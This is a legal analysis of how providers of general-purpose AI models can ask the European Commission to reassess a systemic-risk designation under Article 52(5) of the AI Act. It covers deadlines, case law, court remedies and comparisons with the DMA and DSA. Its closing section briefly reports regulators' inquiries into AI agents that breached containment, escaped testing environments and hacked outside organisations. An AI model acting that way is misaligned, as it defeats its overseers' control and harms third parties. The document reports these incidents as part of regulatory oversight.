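A provider must wait six months before its first request, but Article 52(5) does not specify whether that period starts when the Commission adopts the designation decision or when the provider learns of it. Counting from the later date is safer. There is no final deadline, so the provider can wait two years if its case is improving.

The second six-month waiting period starts only when the Commission decides, "following its reassessment", to maintain the designation. If the Commission refuses to reassess the model, the text does not prevent the provider from submitting a better request the next day. A request too weak to lead to a reassessment could therefore delay the provider less than a plausible one that fails.

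*Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (Council of the European Communities, 1971) sets the usual rules for calculating periods. The day of the event that starts the period does not count, and a period of months ends at the close of the same date in the last month. If that date is a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday, the period continues until the end of the next working day. The regulation refers to acts of the Council or Commission, which probably include the AI Act even though Parliament adopted the Act jointly with the Council.

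Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) modifies these rules by starting time limits on the next working day after the event. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026. Article 12 probably does not apply to reassessment. Its reference to "the time limits under Regulation (EU) 2024/1689" would, on its own, include those in Article 52(5), but Article 1 limits the regulation to evaluations of models and proceedings that may lead to fines, and the Commission adopted it under powers that concern those two subjects. The narrower reading is more convincing because the Commission should not be able to use a power given for something else to change how a period in Article 52 runs.

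The difference is small. Suppose the Commission adopts a designation decision and informs the provider on Friday 15 January 2027. Under the 1971 rules, the six months end on Thursday 15 July, and the provider can file on 16 July. Under Article 12, the period starts on Monday 18 January. It would end on the weekend of 17 and 18 July, so it continues through Monday, and the provider can file on Tuesday 20 July. A provider that waits until then avoids the dispute.

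Providers must file reassessment requests through EU SEND, the Commission's platform for confidential documents. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that accompanies the Guidelines, lists these requests among the documents to submit there. An authorised representative can file for the provider. If the implementing regulation applies, the request also needs a qualified electronic signature, the strictest kind under EU law. It would also count as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement. Following these rules is sensible even if the regulation does not apply.

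### A hypothetical request

Suppose the provider designated on 15 January 2027 offers a text model with 90 billion parameters, trained on 13 trillion tokens using about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission based the designation mainly on the model's results on five benchmarks and its 14,000 registered business users in the EU. All the figures below are invented.

| | At designation, January 2027 | At the request, July 2027 |
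|---|---:|---:|
| Model's average score on the five benchmarks | 78% | 78% |
| Best competitor's average score | 81% | 94% |
| Competing models with a higher average | 2 | 17 |
| EU business users with access | 14,000 | 8,600 |
| EU business users active each month | 6,100 | 2,300 |
| Registered end-users | 2.1 million | 2.2 million |

In a weak request, the provider writes on 20 July that the Commission counted 3,000 business accounts twice, that the model is well below 10^25 FLOP, and that a new filter blocks 99% of dangerous prompts. It also says that interest in the model has "declined considerably" and that a version with 12 billion parameters is now available. The double counting is an old error, and the compute figure has not changed. The filter is open to the Commission's objection to safeguards, the provider gives no figures for the decline, and the smaller version is part of the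 same model. The request therefore gives the Commission almost no basis for reassessing the designation.

In a strong request filed the same day, the provider starts by showing that the model's gap to the leader has grown from 3 points to 16. An outside laboratory has tested all the models under identical conditions, with the filters off, and the provider attaches the laboratory's methods and full results. The provider breaks the scores down by subject and shows that the model is no longer close to the best in any of them. It then reports that it withdrew the model from two cloud platforms in April, and gives the number of business users who lost access on each and monthly figures for active use.

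The provider also addresses the facts that do not help it. Registered end-users have increased by 100,000, so it explains that old accounts stay registered and shows that the number of monthly users has fallen. It acknowledges that falling below 10,000 business users removes only a presumption, and relies on the technical gap to show that the model's impact no longer matches that of the most advanced models.

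The Commission could still disagree, for instance because it thinks a model that scores 78% can cause serious harm whatever rival models can do. If it maintained the designation on 15 October 2027, the provider could ask again from mid-April 2028, with new test results and six more months of usage data.

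## What the Commission must do with a request, and what follows

Under Article 52(5), the Commission "shall take the request into account" but "may decide to reassess" the model. A provider that files a valid request can therefore insist that the Commission consider it, but the wording gives the provider no right to a reassessment.

Taking a request into account must mean considering the reasons for it, not just acknowledging receipt. Even when an EU institution has wide discretion, the EU courts expect it to examine the relevant facts carefully and impartially. Suppose a provider shows that 17 competitors have overtaken its model since designation. If the Commission replied only that the model was very capable when designated, it would not have addressed the reason for the request.

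It is harder to say when the Commission may refuse a request it has properly considered. It might argue that its small evaluation team has more urgent work. That may justify refusing a request that shows little change, but it is a poor reason to refuse one that shows the model is far behind the most advanced models. In competition law, the courts do allow the Commission to reject complaints for lack of priority, but a complainant wants it to act against another company, whereas a provider wants relief from duties the Commission itself imposed.

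### The possible outcomes

If the Commission refuses to reassess the model, the provider's duties continue and no new waiting period starts. The provider can probably use the same reasons again. *Exxonmobil Petroleum & Chemical v Commission and ECHA* (2023) concerned an attempt to remove the chemical phenanthrene from an EU list of hazardous substances. The General Court held that, because no review had taken place, whether the industry's evidence was new depended only on what the authority had considered in its original decision.

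The Commission and the provider may disagree about whether a reassessment has taken place. The Commission might spend weeks checking test results, decide that there is no reason to reassess, and then claim that the six-month wait has begun. In the phenanthrene case, the General Court held that the Commission's request for the European Chemicals Agency's (ECHA) opinion on the new studies was not a re-examination. But re-examining that listing required a separate statutory procedure before ECHA. Under Article 52(5), the Commission both checks whether there is reason to reassess and carries out the reassessment, and the Act describes no procedure for either. A provider should ask the Commission to state in its reply whether it has reassessed the model.

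If the Commission reassesses the model and maintains the designation, the duties continue without a break and the provider must wait six months before asking again. However, the provider can challenge the new decision in court.

If the Commission lifts the designation, the provider's extra duties under Article 55 end, but the duties that apply to every provider of a general-purpose AI model remain. Article 52(5) does not specify when the change takes effect. As with an accepted rebuttal, it would probably take effect when the provider learns of the decision. In that case, the Commission could still fine the provider for breaches committed while the designation was in force.

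Lifting a designation does not end a model's systemic-risk classification if the model separately meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a). The Commission could hardly claim that a model has high-impact capabilities just after finding that it is far behind the best ones. The compute presumption is the more likely obstacle, but a provider whose model has passed the threshold through further training can cite the reassessment as evidence in its rebuttal. The Commission can also designate the model again if, for example, an update makes it much more capable.

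The Commission can lift a designation without a request. As the General Court explained, a body that can adopt a measure can in principle also revoke it, and it can re-examine a decision in the light of new information even if no provision expressly allows this. The six-month wait restricts the provider's right to ask, so the Commission could still lift a designation in the third month.

### While the request is pending

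Article 52(5) sets no deadline for an answer and does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime. A provider that stops testing its model or reporting incidents after filing a request risks a fine, even if the Commission later lifts the designation.

A provider could wait a long time for a decision. In the phenanthrene case, an industry association sent its studies to the Commission on 4 April 2022, and the Commission replied more than eight months later, on 21 December. Slow decisions also limit how often a provider can make requests, because the second six-month wait starts only when the Commission decides to maintain the designation. If the Commission took nine months over each reassessment, a provider could ask only once every 15 months.

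### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to publish a list of the models in the systemic-risk class and to keep it up to date. The list should include models that entered the class by notification as well as designated ones. After lifting a designation, the Commission would have to remove the model from the list, unless it remained in the class for another reason. The Commission does not have to note on the list that a request is pending. A provider's duties follow from the classification, not the list, so a late removal could harm the provider's reputation but would not prolong its duties.

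The Commission must protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets when it publishes the list. This duty could justify leaving out a model that is still in training, because a provider may have to notify the Commission of it long before announcing it. But it is a weak reason for leaving out a model that anyone can already use.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to keep the list of models with systemic risk up to date, though this probably does not oblige it to review designations regularly. A provider might argue that a list with outdated models on it is not up to date, but the list records which models are legally in the class. Article 52(5) governs whether a designated model still belongs there.

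### Procedural rights

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 contains the most detailed procedural rules for providers, but a provider that requests reassessment cannot rely on them because they cover only model evaluations and fine proceedings. In a fine case, the European Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to comment on its preliminary findings and must disclose the documents mentioned in them, with confidential parts removed.

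The regulation could still apply to one part of a reassessment, namely any testing of the model that the Commission does under Article 92 of the Act. For that testing, the Commission could demand the model's weights, its source code and as much access as the provider's own employees have. It could also make the provider switch off logs that would record the testing. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider the expert's links with AI companies, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. The provider can submit observations if it doubts the expert's independence.

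Otherwise, the provider depends mainly on general EU law. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to have EU institutions handle their affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. This includes the right to be heard before an institution takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them, to see their file, and to be given reasons for a decision. Anyone who writes to an EU institution in one of the Treaty languages must also receive an answer in that language, so the Commission could not properly leave a request unanswered.

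In its Guidelines, the European Commission acknowledges these rights for providers whose rebuttals it intends to reject. The paragraph on reassessment does not mention them, but the Charter still applies. How much the Charter requires would depend on the evidence the Commission used. If the Commission relied only on the provider's own figures, the request itself might be a sufficient hearing. If it had run new tests or obtained user numbers from cloud platforms, the provider should be able to comment on that evidence before the decision.

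Article 94 of the Act also gives providers of general-purpose AI models the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. These rights include at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes a measure, unless the matter is urgent. But whether Article 94 covers reassessment is uncertain, because it is in the section on supervision and enforcement, not in the chapter on classification.

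### Going to court over the designation

A provider that believes the Commission should never have designated its model can bring an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). It has two months from the day it receives the decision, and the General Court's rules of procedure add ten days. For a decision received on 15 January 2027, the deadline would be 25 March, almost four months before the provider could first request reassessment.

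The courts apply the deadline strictly. Inpesca, the fishing company, first sued almost nine months after the Commission refused its subsidy. The Court of First Instance recalled that this action failed because it was late, and stopped the company from getting round the deadline by claiming the same money as damages. The same court held in *Cobrecaf SA, Pêche & Froid SA and Klipper investissements SARL v Commission* (1995) that a company that has missed the deadline cannot restart it by asking for reconsideration.

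An action for annulment does not suspend the designation, although the provider can apply for interim relief if it can show urgency. If the provider wins, the designation is treated as if it had never been made, whereas lifting it after a reassessment would probably end it only for the future. Litigation can be slow. The online retailer Zalando challenged its designation under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. According to the European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), the General Court confirmed that designation in September 2025, more than two years after the Commission made it.

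### Going to court over the request

If the Commission does not answer a request, the provider cannot simply treat the silence as a refusal. In *Commission of the European Communities v Greencore Group plc* (2004), the Court of Justice held that the Commission's refund of a sum without interest was not a refusal to pay the interest.

If the Commission does not answer a request, the provider can bring an action for failure to act under Article 265 TFEU. It must first formally call on the Commission to act, and if the Commission does not define its position within two months, the provider has two more months to sue. For example, if the Commission has not answered a request of 20 July 2027 by 20 October and the provider sends a formal call that day, the provider cannot sue until after 20 December, five months after its request. If the provider won, the Commission would have to answer but would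 not have to lift the designation. A refusal counts as an answer, so a provider whose request is refused must seek annulment of the refusal instead.

It is less settled whether a provider can challenge a refusal to reassess. Under the rule in *Inpesca*, an institution must reconsider a final decision if the request relies on substantial new facts, and must then take a new decision that the applicant can challenge. Without such facts, the institution can refuse, and an action against the refusal is inadmissible. The Court of First Instance found that the Commission had relied on the wrong legal provision when it refused Inpesca's request. The company still lost, because the court examined the facts itself and found none that was both new and substantial.

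Read literally, "may decide to reassess" conflicts with this rule, because it would let the Commission refuse even when the new facts are substantial. The Commission could argue that Article 52(5) prevails because it is more specific. The provider could reply that the court derived the duty from general principles of administrative law, and that the legislature would have needed clearer words to remove it. The provider's argument is stronger when the new facts would plainly change the result, since a refusal would then keep the provider under duties that the criteria no longer justify.

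The phenanthrene case offers a simpler route to challenging a refusal. According to the General Court, when a provision gives someone the right to ask the Commission to start a procedure, the Commission's refusal is a decision that person can challenge. ExxonMobil failed because EU chemicals law gave companies no right to request a re-examination, and the court would not create one. Article 52(5) expressly gives providers the right to request a reassessment. The Commission might object that opening a reassessment is only a preliminary step, but the court treated the right to request a procedure as a separate reason for allowing a challenge.

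A court would therefore probably hear the provider's case. It would check whether the Commission had considered the reasons in the request, established the facts correctly and explained its refusal. It would be reluctant to replace the Commission's technical judgement with its own, but it could annul the refusal, and the Commission would then have to reconsider the request.

A decision to maintain the designation after a reassessment is easier to challenge. In *Inpesca*, the Court of First Instance explained that a decision merely confirms an earlier one if it contains nothing new and the institution has not re-examined the applicant's circumstances. A reassessment is such a re-examination, so the resulting decision does not merely confirm the original designation. If the court annulled the new decision, the original designation would remain in force until the Commission decided again.

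The *Inpesca* rule might also help a provider that cannot use Article 52(5) because its model entered the class through a rejected rebuttal. The rejection is a Commission decision that becomes final if the provider does not challenge it, and if the model later falls far behind its competitors, that could be a substantial new fact. The Commission could cite the court's refusal to create a new procedure for ExxonMobil, but in that case the Commission had no power to re-examine ECHA's decision, whereas here it would be reconsidering its own.

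### Review under two other EU laws

Two other EU laws let the Commission designate companies or services for stricter rules. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", large companies with platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. The strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The table compares Article 52(5) of the AI Act with Article 4 of the DMA and Article 33(5) of the DSA. The DMA text is from EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, and the DSA text is from the compliance firm Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

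| | AI Act, Article 52(5) | DMA, Article 4 | DSA, Article 33(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest review or release | Six months after designation | Any time | After a full year below the threshold |
| Grounds | New reasons since designation | Substantial change in the facts, or incomplete, incorrect or misleading information | Too few users |
| Regular review | None | At least every three years | None in Article 33(5), but platforms publish user numbers every six months |
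| Commission's duty | Take the request into account | Adopt a decision if a regular review shows that the facts have changed | End the designation when the condition is met |

The DMA's most useful feature for a company is that incorrect information is a ground for review. This lets a gatekeeper ask the Commission to correct an error long after the deadline for going to court. Article 52(5) gives providers no equivalent right.

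The European Commission reserves a similar power in the Guidelines. After accepting a rebuttal, it may reverse its decision if the facts change substantially or if it relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. These grounds are almost the same as those in the DMA, but here the Commission can use them only to return a model to the systemic-risk class.

Gatekeepers have less of an advantage when they request a review themselves. Like Article 52(5), the DMA provides only that the Commission "may" reconsider the designation, but it does not expressly require the Commission to take the request into account. Any change the gatekeeper relies on must also concern the facts on which the Commission based its decision, so a competitor's progress, usually the best ground under Article 52(5), would not obviously qualify.

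The DSA gives companies the strongest right, because the Commission "shall terminate" the designation when the number of users has stayed below the threshold for a year. The company does not have to show that its platform has become less risky. The Commission reported that by November 2025 it had adopted 25 designation decisions under the DSA and ended one designation. A provider with a strong case could leave the AI Act's systemic-risk class sooner than a platform could lose its DSA status, but only if the Commission agreed to reassess its model and decided quickly.

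A newly designated platform has four months to comply with the DSA, according to the European Commission, and a gatekeeper has six months to comply with the DMA. But the provider of a model designated under Article 52(4) of the AI Act takes on its new duties as soon as it learns of the decision.

Some of these differences are reasonable. The DSA's rule can be automatic because it depends on a single number. Annex XIII has seven criteria and no pass mark, so the Commission has to weigh the evidence, and testing a model takes much more work than reading a user count. The six-month wait is also reasonable, because it stops providers from filing a request after every new benchmark. But none of this explains why the Commission has no deadline, or why it may refuse to reassess a model even when the evidence is strong. The lack of regular reviews is hardest to defend, because the standard for AI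 models rises as competitors improve. A three-year cycle like the DMA's would be too slow for AI models, but an annual review could identify those that have fallen far behind.

### Practice up to December 2026

The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. He writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office must therefore have its own working view of which models count as systemic-risk models.

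The scientific panel, whose qualified alerts can lead to designation, has also started work. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes it as 60 independent experts who had recently held their first meeting. The panel then held a special meeting on 9 October and a second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Between those meetings, it contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, and whether the EU was affected.

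Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the investigation concerned AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. These inquiries concern the companies' conduct and safety practices, not designation.

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a designation under Article 52(4), a qualified alert or a reassessment request, and the Commission has not published an official list of systemic-risk models. Reassessment requests may have been filed without becoming public, because providers file them confidentially. The missing list is harder to explain. Article 52(6) sets no date for the first version, but the classification rules have applied for 16 months, and the Commission publishes a list of the platforms it has designated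 under the DSA. It made the first 19 of those designations only seven months after the DSA's publication.

When the Commission receives a reassessment request, it must also decide how far to trust the provider's tests. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers make debatable choices about which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these as choices. The paper proposes a public taxonomy to make these choices visible. The Commission has more leverage in a reassessment than in ordinary supervision, because the provider must give detailed reasons and the Commission can refuse a request that leaves out how the provider tested its model. If the Commission designated its first model in December 2026, it could receive such a request in June 2027 at the earliest.
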